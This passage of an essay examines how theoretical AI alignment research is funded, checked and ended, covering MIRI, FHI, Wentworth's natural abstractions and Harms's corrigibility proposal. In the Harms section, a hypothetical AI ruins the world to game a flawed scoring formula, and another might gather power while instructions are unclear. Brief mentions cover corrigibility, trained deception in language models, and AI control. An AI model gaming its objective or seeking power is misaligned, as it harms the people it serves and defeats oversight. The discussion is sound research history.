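Some evidence suggests that good projects still go unfunded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations that went beyond what Tallinn was funding, so that other donors could take them up. The Alignment Project provides stronger evidence, because its budget grew by £12 million while its applicants were waiting. At the average grant, that paid for about 27 of the 60 projects. OpenAI said its share simply allowed the project to support more of the proposals it had already vetted.

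Resolution's founders have money, but they say one of the bottlenecks is a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new teams. They admit they may make it worse by recruiting the same people. If the number of experienced theorists is fixed for the next two years, a well-paying new employer mostly moves them from one group to another. Timaeus has already lost its head of research and other staff this way, though it helped set up the new organisation and presumably thinks the work will go faster there.

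The field can be short of both money and people, because they run short at different stages. Möhn needed two paid years of study, which a fairly small sum would have covered. Resolution has $108 million but doesn't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry about the effect on the next generation. They would welcome postdoc-like posts for young researchers with their own agendas. Funding such posts would produce experienced theorists, but only after several years.

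A harsher objection is that a large increase in funding could make the field worse. Some alignment researchers argue that the typical researcher, not the best one, determines which work a field's members admire. If a government suddenly spent billions on alignment, thousands of people would relabel their existing work as alignment and soon be reviewing each other's proposals. Good work might still get funded, but newcomers and outside funders would struggle to find it. Cancer research can tolerate some of this because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment theory has no such test, since a theorem can be correct and still not apply to real AI systems.

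Critics of this argument point out that machine learning is huge, gets a lot of public money and still makes progress. They also note that France, where the state pays for many secure posts in mathematics, has won nearly as many Fields Medals, the subject's best-known prize, as the United States. Some doubt that private grant-makers examine the technical details much more closely than governments would.

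The French example suggests that secure posts are good for producing mathematics, and a referee can check a proof whoever paid for it. But a funder of alignment theory also has to judge whether the mathematics bears on alignment, which is why the Alignment Project made relevance the first of its five criteria. Bergemann and Morris's work on what AI systems should forget may turn out to be very useful for alignment, or it may be good economics relabelled as alignment research. AISI will have a final report from each project, but it may take much longer than the grant to find out whether the work was useful.

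## How does work done in isolation get checked?

Experiments often fail when the ideas behind them are wrong, but theorists seldom get that kind of correction. A careful reader may find a mistake in a proof, but can't tell from the proof alone whether the result applies to AI systems that don't exist yet.

Supervisors, and later referees, check doctoral students' work. People at a small nonprofit have colleagues to check theirs, though by Matolcsi's account that didn't stop ARC from putting off its hardest questions. Independent researchers have to persuade other people to check their work, usually for free.

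### Where the criticism comes from

Anyone can comment on a draft posted to LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. One regular finds that talking to other members in calls, messages and long comment threads raises objections he could have thought of himself, but only much later. But nobody has to read a post, and a long technical one may get no serious readers.

Exchanging ideas quickly can also make them harder to check. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, noted that researchers spread their ideas over many media to exchange them faster, which makes the field hard for newcomers to navigate. A critic first has to work out which earlier posts the latest one depends on. Arb Research helps a little by listing the standing critiques of each agenda.

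Votes are a poor guide to quality. Wentworth (2024) dismissed most alignment research in *The Field of AI Alignment*, which received 328 karma, LessWrong's measure of approval. In the site's yearly review, where readers score older posts, one reviewer gave it −4 and guessed that it got so much karma only because it was provocative. Another gave it +4 after paying it little attention when it came out and finding much of it insightful on rereading.

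A shared office such as Constellation or Mox gives a theorist people who will quickly notice if an explanation makes no sense, but few of them will know the mathematics well enough to find a mistake in a proof. More people with that knowledge come to ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment that began in 2024, where participants propose and lead the sessions. According to *Announcing ILIADIII*, the organisers planned for 150 to 200 people at the third conference, in Berkeley in August 2026, with free tickets and help with travel costs for those who needed it, which matters to researchers with no employer to pay for them. The conference lasts five days, so a researcher may hear that an assumption looks odd, but nobody will have time to check a long proof.

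The ILIAD organisers therefore started a journal for the conference. Gietelink Oldenziel explained in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that the journal's editors ask whether at least a few researchers would find a paper significantly more useful than what already exists, rather than whether it is novel enough to publish. A paper that only compares definitions of "agent" would therefore be welcome. The first issue attracted enough good submissions, which had been the main uncertainty, but the organisers reported in the same piece that running the journal was onerous and that applying a consistent standard was hard.

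Referees are also hard to find. For papers that cross disciplines, the editors may ask the authors to help find reviewers who are qualified and "reasonably unbiased". A few dozen people work on theory, and some agendas have only two researchers, so anyone who knows the mathematics is likely to be a friend or rival of the author.

Mainstream venues have more referees. AAAI (2025), a large association of AI researchers, published a volume of papers from a special track on alignment at its 2025 conference. Referees from outside alignment research can check a proof and point to older work that the author missed. They are less likely to know whether the result would matter for a system more capable than its operators, and such systems are usually the reason for doing the work.

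Fellowships come closest to replacing a supervisor, since a mentor sees the work in progress and can catch mistakes early. Fellows also argue with each other. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique of Wentworth's main idea, grew out of a conversation between Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail, and fellows in an agent foundations programme that LTFF funded. But mentors tend to pick fellows who like their agenda, and the fellowship ends after a few months.

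### Wentworth's natural abstractions

Wentworth's own programme has had more outside criticism than most. It starts from the problem that a person and an AI system may both have something like the concept of a tree, but an instruction about trees will go wrong if the two concepts differ enough. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds in the same environment end up with roughly the same concepts, because only some ways of summarising the world are useful for prediction. For example, a mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair on the cat is moving, because that never affects the mouse in a way it could predict.

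In 2023 three researchers spent a long post setting out the programme and its weaknesses. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, discussed their draft with Wentworth and agreed with him that the subject was important for alignment. They were less happy with the theory:

- Its results depended on how one chose to describe a system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position then reveals the side. If a physicist describes the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the distance no longer reveals the side, so the shared information has gone.
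- Some theorems covered only what survives at infinite distance. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to it and is lost in noise long before another galaxy, so a theory of infinite distances leaves out the gear.
- No theorem showed that different minds would converge on the same concepts, which was the central claim.

They also criticised how Wentworth worked. In April, September and December 2021 he had expected to run experiments soon, but by the time of the critique there had been no major ones. He wrote informally, and in one post he said he would ignore the mathematical subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". Chan, Lang and Jenner were the first to write out full statements and proofs of two of his theorems, about 18 months after he had sketched them. Wentworth told them that the proof sketch for another theorem was incorrect and that the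 theorem might be false.

The critique changed at least one of Wentworth's claims. He had called it "basically proven" that a short summary can hold all the information about a system that is relevant far away from it. The three pointed out that his theorems didn't address how long the summary would be, and he agreed in his reply that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much.

A second reviewer, who had studied Wentworth's work the year before, admired his ambition but found the technical ideas oversold whenever he looked at them closely. He called his own review half-finished and thought the other three had done a better job. Lang did his share as a scholar in the training programme now called MATS, which in effect paid for part of their time.

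About two and a half years later the theory looked quite different. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may use different concepts to do it. An example is two separate chunks of gas in a container at equilibrium. Alice's concept, Λ, is the temperature. Once she knows it, the molecules in one chunk tell her nothing more about those in the other. Either chunk alone is also enough to work out the temperature almost exactly:

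H(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ ε

Here H is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing one chunk, and ε is a small error. A concept that meets both conditions is a "natural latent".

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's concept then determines Alice's, up to a small error. Bob only has to make the same predictions as Alice and have a concept that accounts for the whole connection between the two chunks. Both chunks carry information about the temperature, so whatever connects them in Bob's model must contain that information too.

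They also prove that no weaker condition is enough. Bob could use a complete description of the first chunk as his "concept", which trivially accounts for the connection between the two chunks. For Alice's guarantee to cover this case, she must be able to recover her concept from the first chunk alone. The same argument applies to the second chunk.

The worked example uses a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. A person who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem gives an upper bound of about 0.12 bits on the uncertainty of a person who knows the coin's exact bias. Direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, well below the bound.

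The theorem answers several of the complaints from 2023. It has a precise statement and a proof, needs only two parts of the world at a finite distance, and allows for error. The problem of how to describe the system remains, but Wentworth and Lorell now explicitly assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts. They also say that a natural latent doesn't always exist.

The 2025 paper reports no experiments and cites other people's evidence that neural networks learn similar concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner had found that evidence mixed. In one study, networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations. None of the five works the paper cites is about information bottlenecks, an existing method for finding short summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought this method had much the same motivation as this research,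 and a referee would probably have asked about it.

It is still unclear whether the wider hypothesis is falsifiable. In a later forum exchange, a critic asked its supporters what would count as strong evidence against it, if systems that hadn't converged on the same concepts didn't.

### Harms's corrigibility formula

Critics found the gaps in Wentworth's work, but Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, had to find his own worst mistake. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being changed or shut down. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to add corrigibility to a system with some other goal, such as curing cancer. Harms thought the other goal would always conflict with corrigibility, as in the off-switch problem. In 2024 he proposed making corrigibility the system's only goal, a strategy he called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*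 (Potham and Harms, 2025) later described it as building AI models whose overriding aim is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them.

Harms wanted a formula for that power. In a simplified version, the AI's score is the average of

*v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′))

where *v* and *v*′ are two sets of human values drawn at random. The outcome *f*(*v*′, *v*) is what the AI brings about when a person really holds values *v*′ but acts as if they held *v*. The first term rewards the AI for doing what people's actions ask for. Harms subtracted the second term to give a sensible zero, so that someone whose actions made no difference would have no power.

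The subtraction makes it fail. Suppose people are equally likely to want apples or pears. They value the fruit they want at 1, the other fruit at 0 and a ruined world at −10. One AI delivers whatever fruit a person asks for. Another delivers the requested fruit when the person really wants the other one, but ruins the world when the person asks for the fruit they want.

| Values drawn | Obedient AI's score | Destructive AI's score |
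|---|---|---|
| The same (half the time) | 0 | 0 |
| Different (half the time) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The destructive AI easily gets the higher score because the formula subtracts the value of the ruined world, turning −10 into a gain. When the two sets of values are the same, the terms cancel and the ruin doesn't lower its score. People usually do ask for what they want, and in those cases this AI would destroy everything.

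Harms published the mistake himself in 2025, about a year after the original proposal, and added warnings to the old posts that link to the correction. Removing the subtracted term fixes the fruit example, giving the obedient AI a score of 1 and the destructive one −4.5. But he worried that an AI using the repaired formula might respond to ambiguous instructions by gathering power for purposes most people share until someone clarified the instructions. He discarded the formula but kept it as a cautionary example.

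In *0. CAST*, Harms thanked eight people for early feedback on the proposal, including Nate Soares of MIRI and Steven Byrnes, and a ninth for working on the research with him in depth. None of the researchers who read it seems to have noticed the problem, and as far as Harms knows, no colleague at MIRI seriously checked the formula. He found the mistake while working through a toy problem that another forum member had asked him about.

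Harms did learn of two other problems through conversation. He had hoped that an imperfectly corrigible AI would help its developers improve it. Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, convinced him that a small improvement in behaviour might require a completely different design. Gillen and Wentworth also persuaded him that developers would run out of useful warning signs long before the system was safe. An engineer who stops an engine's noise can run the engine to check whether the underlying fault is fixed, but running a very powerful AI to check a fix could be catastrophic.

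Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best target. The formula was the part of the proposal that another person could have checked by hand in an afternoon. Some readers think it never mattered, since nobody trains current models with one, and they may be right.

Few people were in a position to check work on corrigibility. Wilbin, who interviewed Harms for a podcast in October 2025, reported Harms's view that effectively nobody works on it full time.

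### The quarrel over insularity

Although few people check theoretical work, Wentworth more or less advised theorists in a 2024 post against looking for more critics in the rest of the field. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth thought the field selects for people who work on tractable problems. A newcomer might spend a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly see that they are getting nowhere, and leave for policy work. Another might work on debate, produce something tangible, and get more funding, whether or not the result helps. He also thought that people avoid hard problems as soon as they see no way in, and find reasons afterwards. He proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly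 separate from the existing field, and gave ILIAD as an example.

He didn't argue for the claim that most work is useless. He linked to older posts, told researchers who disagreed to argue there, and apologised for being unfair to them. A reviewer later said he had also got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in MATS.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by the praise but unhappy about the rest. He found blanket dismissals silly and listed mainstream work he valued, including debate, tools for finding concepts inside models, and alarming demonstrations, which probably influence policy more than a long essay. He complained of isolation and a "self-satisfied sense of superiority" in parts of the community around LessWrong. He thought this attitude was growing as the rest of the field became more respectable, and that it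 would make theory harder to defend to everyone else. A harsher comment, signed with his initials, described an imaginary physicist called John who provocatively dismisses other people's work because criticising it carefully would require knowing what they are doing.

Adam Shai, who co-founded Simplex and disagrees with much of the mainstream himself, agreed with him. Shai wrote that critics of the mainstream have to show that it is wrong or do the work better. He argued that testing an idea with a real experiment or model persuades other people and is also one of the main ways to find out whether you have fooled yourself. He warned theorists against settling into the role of the outsider who talks about interesting things and makes no real progress. Another commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* made a similar point by citing a remark by Conor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture,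 that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality.

Vanessa Kosoy agreed that mainstream work is valuable but thought that one more person adds more to theoretical work, because far fewer people do it. She expects poor prospects without progress in theory, however much other work gets done. She also shared Wentworth's worry that theorists would find it harder to attract people and money, and to keep a good discussion going, as the rest of the field grew. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), attended by more than 200 people, gives that worry some support. Its programme moved away from open-ended questions towards concrete problems such as safety standards that outsiders can audit.

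Kosoy credits MIRI with founding the subject and is grateful for its past support, but she thinks it became something of an echo chamber and, out of hubris, ignored earlier research. When MIRI gave up on its own programme, many people concluded that the whole approach was hopeless.

Her argument for more theorists is compatible with Shai's argument for testing ideas, and the history of natural abstractions suggests that theorists need people from both sides. Chan wrote out the first full proof of one of Wentworth's theorems and co-wrote the experiment in which identical networks learned different representations. A mostly separate community of physicists would have fewer critics like him.

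When a reader suggested in the comments that research on the inner workings of models might turn out to solve real problems, Wentworth conceded that it was plausibly on track to do so, given about ten times as long as he thinks is left.

### Should newcomers work alone?

There doesn't seem to be a survey of loneliness or burnout among independent alignment researchers, so the evidence comes from what a few of them have written. Several wrote about it in a forum discussion in the months after FTX collapsed, when funding was short. One had spent nine months building skills and a few more working independently in London. He found it hard to learn to do research without feedback from someone more experienced, and hard to know whether to persist with an idea or drop it. He offered to share a workspace and regular feedback with anyone nearby.

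Another researcher had given up income and a career in ordinary machine learning out of a sense of duty and impending doom. He thought he would be much more effective in a group, where someone else could write some of the code and a reviewer could point out his mistakes. People who are content working alone have less reason to join such a discussion, so the discussion probably makes independent work look worse than it is.

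A researcher at FAR.AI argued in the same discussion that most juniors shouldn't work this way. He said he knew of no other field where beginners work without supervision, and that a mediocre doctorate at least earns a title, while two years of failed independent research leave a person with very little. Another commenter guessed that the best juniors could lead a team after a year or two of alignment research on their own.

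One reply brought up Einstein, who did his most famous early work outside a university but wasn't cut off. A commenter on Wentworth's post also cited him to argue that new fields need people willing to stay confused for years without publishing. Another reader there pointed out that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters in his lifetime and received more than 16,200, and that a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann, helped him with general relativity.

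Some people with the right training can't find anyone to work with. A doctoral student in physics, the kind of recruit Wentworth wanted, commented on his post that they had no research ideas of their own yet but would happily be an underpaid assistant to someone with grand theoretical ambitions. The only route they knew of was MATS, where they feared they would end up working on problems because they were easy rather than important. Gietelink Oldenziel has since announced three extra groups of fellows at Iliad, the organisation behind the conference, all due to start before the end of 2026. His reasons included the number and quality of applicants and his belief that there isn't much time left.

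## Why do researchers and organisations stop?

Only three of the 70 organisations in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* had closed, all in 2024. MIRI gave up most of its technical research, Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University ended. Together they had 25 FTE, about 4 per cent of the staff in the table.

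The true number of closures is probably higher. The table shows no closures before 2024, although about 50 of the organisations date from before then. McAleese was searching in 2025, and a group that folded long ago is much harder to find than one with a working website. Ought, which turned Möhn down in 2018, isn't in the table. Its main product, a research assistant called Elicit, became a separate company in 2023.

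FHI no longer exists, but MIRI is still running as an advocacy group. The table gives no reason for the end of the New York group, though Bowman went to work at Anthropic. MIRI is the easiest of the three to study because its leaders have explained their changes of direction in public since 2013.

### From outreach to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute was working on alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in extinction risks and clearer reasoning.

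In 2013 MIRI dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute, along with its annual conference and rationality training, to concentrate on research. It expected little from more public outreach, partly because FHI and a new centre at Cambridge had the backing of famous universities (MIRI, 2013). Its leaders preferred mathematics to research on AI strategy because few people could do good strategic work, and because mathematicians can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries. When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

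MIRI planned to start with workshops for four to eight people, at about $5,000 each, to learn what produced good mathematics before it hired anyone. In 2014 it published its agent foundations agenda, which was its main research for the next three years.

### The engineering programme

By 2017 MIRI's leaders thought they had found work that more people could do, and that year they advertised for exceptional software engineers (MIRI, 2017). Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that until then only an unusual kind of mathematician had been able to speed up the institute's research.

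The new staff wrote software to test ideas about alignment, much of it in the programming language Haskell. MIRI's most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust a neural network step by step during training, with something as widely applicable but easier to understand and align. Soares thought it would be a while before the replacement could sort pictures of cats, but he wrote that nobody on the team expected the research to die out soon.

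MIRI's spending grew from $2.1 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2018 (MIRI, 2018), and to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. That December, Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", because he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders can't easily tell either, because MIRI had decided by 2018 to keep most of this research private.

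Lack of money doesn't explain the failure. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million, SFF gave $903,000 and then awarded another $563,000, and other donors gave about $1.1 million. Soares and his colleagues worried that they were moving too slowly to finish before someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the work, and others tried something new. Over the next two years MIRI kept its agent foundations team but didn't try to expand it.

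### Policy before research

In 2023 Malo Bourgon, who had run MIRI's operations, became chief executive, and Soares became president. MIRI already said in its post about the new leadership that technical research was no longer its top priority. In January 2024 Bourgon ranked MIRI's new priorities as policy, then communications to support it, then research. MIRI's main aim would be an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

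Bourgon gave two reasons in the MIRI strategy update. First, the institute's leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of them expected. Second, the public had been more receptive than they expected. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Bourgon still thought that policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

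In autumn 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one person who said 52. Nine years is a short time for theoretical research, and MIRI had already spent about that long on agent foundations.

Lisa Thiergart managed MIRI's research programme, according to Stewart, a member of the communications team. In a footnote, she disagreed with the new strategy. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that the agent foundations work, for example, could provide theory for safety standards. She also expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within three years.

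### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the institute's agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that it would get significant results in the time available. The newsletter opened with MIRI's plans for telling policymakers and the public why frontier AI development must urgently stop.

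MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, funded by donations made specifically for it. They decided against both, but the newsletter doesn't give their reasons.

MIRI could have afforded to keep the team. In late 2024 it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve and to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025. If each of the 10 full-time equivalents in McAleese's table cost $200,000 a year, keeping them would have added $2 million to annual spending. The reserves would then have covered somewhat under two years instead of just over two.

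Several readers of the newsletter were puzzled, and one asked why MIRI, which campaigns for a pause, would drop the research a pause is supposed to make time for. A staff member replied that MIRI still supported some alignment work and was open to supporting more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it. He still thought it was good that the research existed.

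This reply suggests that short forecasts weren't the whole explanation, because a successful halt would remove the deadline. Another reason may be that, according to a footnote in the January update, Soares and Yudkowsky don't think people should attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would rather humanity found ways to enhance human intelligence and left the problem to the smarter people who result. Today's theorists would have little to do under that plan, however long the halt lasted.

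One commenter outside MIRI had drafted an open letter against the split, but changed his mind after talking to the team. He concluded that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their budget, than in one that had lost hope in their work. He had spent several weeks helping them arrange fiscal sponsorship and expected it to work for most of them as individuals, but as a group they had not agreed on a leader or an agenda.

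### Losing a post at MIRI

Abram Demski, a member of the team, had been out of work for just over a month when he published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024. He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year, first to MIRI's discussions about the team's future, then to grant applications and job hunting. He had no funding yet and had decided to stop worrying about it for a while and go back to research.

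He also asked readers for monthly donations through Patreon. He liked the idea of living on gifts from people who valued his work, without having to justify it regularly in applications. At first his highest level was $50 a month, and commenters told him to add bigger ones. He would need 150 people at $50 a month to match the $90,000 a year Wentworth expected in 2021, but only 15 at $500. When he added a $500 level, one person promptly took it.

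Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue the same research, mainly on AI systems that modify themselves, and he meant to. But he wanted to change how he worked, because years of secretive research had left him feeling somewhat burned out. He found it hard to see how secret work could affect the world, and he thought it went more slowly because nobody outside could respond to it. MIRI had always had an idea that something would happen if the team came up with something good enough, but he never knew what.

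Demski was still independent in April 2026, according to MATS's *Abram Demski* page, and by then was also a MATS mentor with his own stream. Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI theorist, has the Eisenstat Research Program, which did well in SFF's 2025 round. A well-known theorist can evidently find funding after losing a post, but Demski spent months looking for it before and after he left MIRI.

MIRI has kept its new focus. In 2026 its blog has policy memos and a news service about AI, and technical alignment is a small part of MIRI's work.

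### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005. According to its closing notice, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, a longtime researcher there, wrote in its final report that a flexible, fast-moving institute didn't fit well with the university's rigid rules and slow decisions. Oxford has said much less about its reasons.

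A freeze on hiring and fundraising is very damaging to an institute whose researchers are on fixed-term contracts. The institute can't replace anyone who leaves, and it has less and less to offer those who stay. If everyone is on a three-year contract, the institute will be empty within three years unless the faculty agrees to renewals.

In 2013 MIRI's leaders envied the prestige FHI got from its university. But FHI's researchers didn't have the tenure that protects professors like Stuart Russell, so they depended on the faculty's goodwill. MIRI could change its strategy without asking anyone, so its theorists could lose their posts just as easily. Donors didn't make the decision in either case.

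### Where the theorists went

MIRI's review of 2020 names many of the people whose work MIRI was proud of, so it is a useful starting point for tracing people. The table follows six of them.

| Name | Post in 2020 | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | Left in 2024 to work independently |
| Abram Demski | MIRI | Independent since 2024, and a MATS mentor |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI | Joined Anthropic |
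| Buck Shlegeris | MIRI | Runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Independent, with MIRI's support | Directs CORAL |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI, and research associate at MIRI | Co-founded Aligned AI, a small company |

The table covers six people chosen by hand, so it can't show how often theorists leave, and some of the six may have moved again. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), a paper on AI systems that develop their own goals during training, had five authors, and the table includes only two of them, Garrabrant and Hubinger.

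The six are also a favourable sample, since an annual review covers people who have published. Most of MIRI's engineers worked on research it kept private, so the review barely mentions them, although some were leaving at the time. The review also omits people who never found a post, such as Möhn.

All six stayed in AI safety, but only Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy clearly continued with agent foundations. In 2020 Hubinger was comparing proposals for safe AI on paper and analysing debate mathematically. His best-known work at Anthropic is experimental, including a 2024 study in which he and his colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively and then tried to remove the deception. Shlegeris made a similar change outside the companies. Theorists can leave theory while staying in alignment, and a headcount by organisation wouldn't show this.

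The table lists only one move to a frontier company. CHAI's list of former doctoral students, the nearest thing to systematic alumni data, shows that five of 15 made such a move. But CHAI's students mostly work on machine learning, so companies have more obvious jobs for them than for people who study agents in the abstract.

### Leaving the companies

Researchers also leave the frontier companies. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had recently left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the researchers who had studied how alignment ideas spread. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team, had resigned in May. OpenAI had started the team the year before, aiming to solve alignment in four years, and disbanded it after they left.

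Few of these departures helped theory outside the companies. Leike, Schulman and Kirchner all went to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, went on to run the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Christiano, who left OpenAI and then founded ARC, is the clearest example of a move from a company to theory at a nonprofit.

Company researchers lose less than nonprofit researchers when their team closes. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven members of that team, which promoted the company's stated mission, moved to other teams. When MIRI's agent foundations team closed, its researchers had to look for grants.

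Some people choose independent research despite its insecurity. Gretta Duleba managed MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half, then helped Yudkowsky with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares. After the book came out, she wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that she was "wildly underutilized" and had always been better suited to mathematical problems. In 2026 she left on good terms to do technical alignment research independently, and applied to SFF for funding. MIRI had made the opposite choice two years earlier, when it let researchers go.

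### Which causes matter most

The main recorded reason for stopping at MIRI is that its leaders lost belief in the research. They ended the engineering programme while donors were still giving generously, and let the agent foundations team go when MIRI had $16 million in the bank. Matolcsi left ARC after becoming very sceptical of its agenda. In each case, someone who knew the work well stopped expecting it to succeed. That is a reasonable ground for stopping, but it is hard for outsiders to check such a judgement, especially when much of the work is secret.

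Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon make such a loss of belief more likely, since an agenda that might succeed in thirty years is worth much less to someone who expects AGI in nine. But people with similar worries draw different conclusions. The commenter who had drafted the open letter thought agent foundations should stay alive so that researchers could make use of a period when AI systems can help with the work. Christiano is preparing ARC for much the same opportunity. MIRI's leaders expected too little from the research to keep it going for that reason.

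Money matters far more to individuals than to institutions. Möhn, for example, left because nobody would pay for the next stage. An institution with two years of reserves has time to reconsider its strategy, but someone on a six-month grant may have to quit before finding out whether the idea was any good. Accounts by well-known theorists therefore probably make money look less important than it is.

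Higher pay must draw some theorists to the companies, though none of the people above gives it as a reason, and people seldom would in a public farewell. Access to computing power is a weaker explanation for anyone working with proofs. Joining a company does not guarantee it either, since Leike complained that his team at OpenAI struggled to get enough. Computing power may become a stronger reason as theorists, including ARC's, make more use of AI systems to search for proofs and algorithms.

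## What theory has come out of these settings, and who has used it?

The agent foundations team left MIRI in 2024, but anyone can still use the theorems it published. Other theorists may cite a result or build on it, experimenters may test it on working AI systems, and a company may change how it trains or tests its models because of it. Citations are the easiest of these to get and the weakest evidence that a theory helps with alignment, since a paper may mention another only in passing.

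Six bodies of work from the nonprofits and universities have progressed to different degrees. The theory of debate, which researchers at a company and a government institute have developed, is a useful comparison.

### Reasoning without enough time or knowledge

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners who are uncertain about something they could calculate but haven't yet, such as the 87,653rd digit of π. The laws of probability allow uncertainty about a coin that nobody has looked at, but if that digit is a 7, they require a perfect reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, because the rules of arithmetic imply both. All five authors worked at MIRI.

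"Logical Induction" treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Its prices are good enough if no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and can't risk unlimited losses can make unlimited profits from them.

Suppose a share pays $1 if the *n*th digit of π is a 7, and a reasoner prices it at 50 cents for every large *n*. A trader who sells one share a day, each for a different digit, gains 50 cents about nine days in ten and loses 50 cents on the other, for an average profit of 40 cents a day indefinitely. Prices that meet the standard must therefore settle near 10 cents. "Logical Induction" proves that such prices also become logically consistent in the limit, and that they reflect many patterns in mathematics long before anyone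 has proved the individual statements.

They found an algorithm that meets the standard, but called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it has no way to choose which questions to work on. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer later developed a related theory for agents that make decisions as well as hold beliefs. Nobody seems to have run a logical inductor on a problem of practical size.

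Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent can reason about a world too complicated for it to describe fully. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world and shifts its confidence among them as evidence arrives. In such a world, the true description isn't on the list. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who began publishing the theory on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in 2020, let a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent then picks the action with the best average result in the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

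For example, one slot machine always pays 40 cents, and another pays $1 with a probability that may change from play to play, anywhere between 30 and 80 per cent. A Bayesian who treats every probability in that range as equally likely values the second machine at 55 cents and plays it. An infra-Bayesian agent values it at 30 cents, so it plays the first.

Kosoy has published parts of this work in peer-reviewed venues, with a 75-page article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025 and a paper at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites both, along with two statements of her alignment agenda. The closest thing to a test is *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). These agents optimise worst-case performance, so doing better on that measure mainly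 shows that the method works as designed.

### What training leaves inside a network

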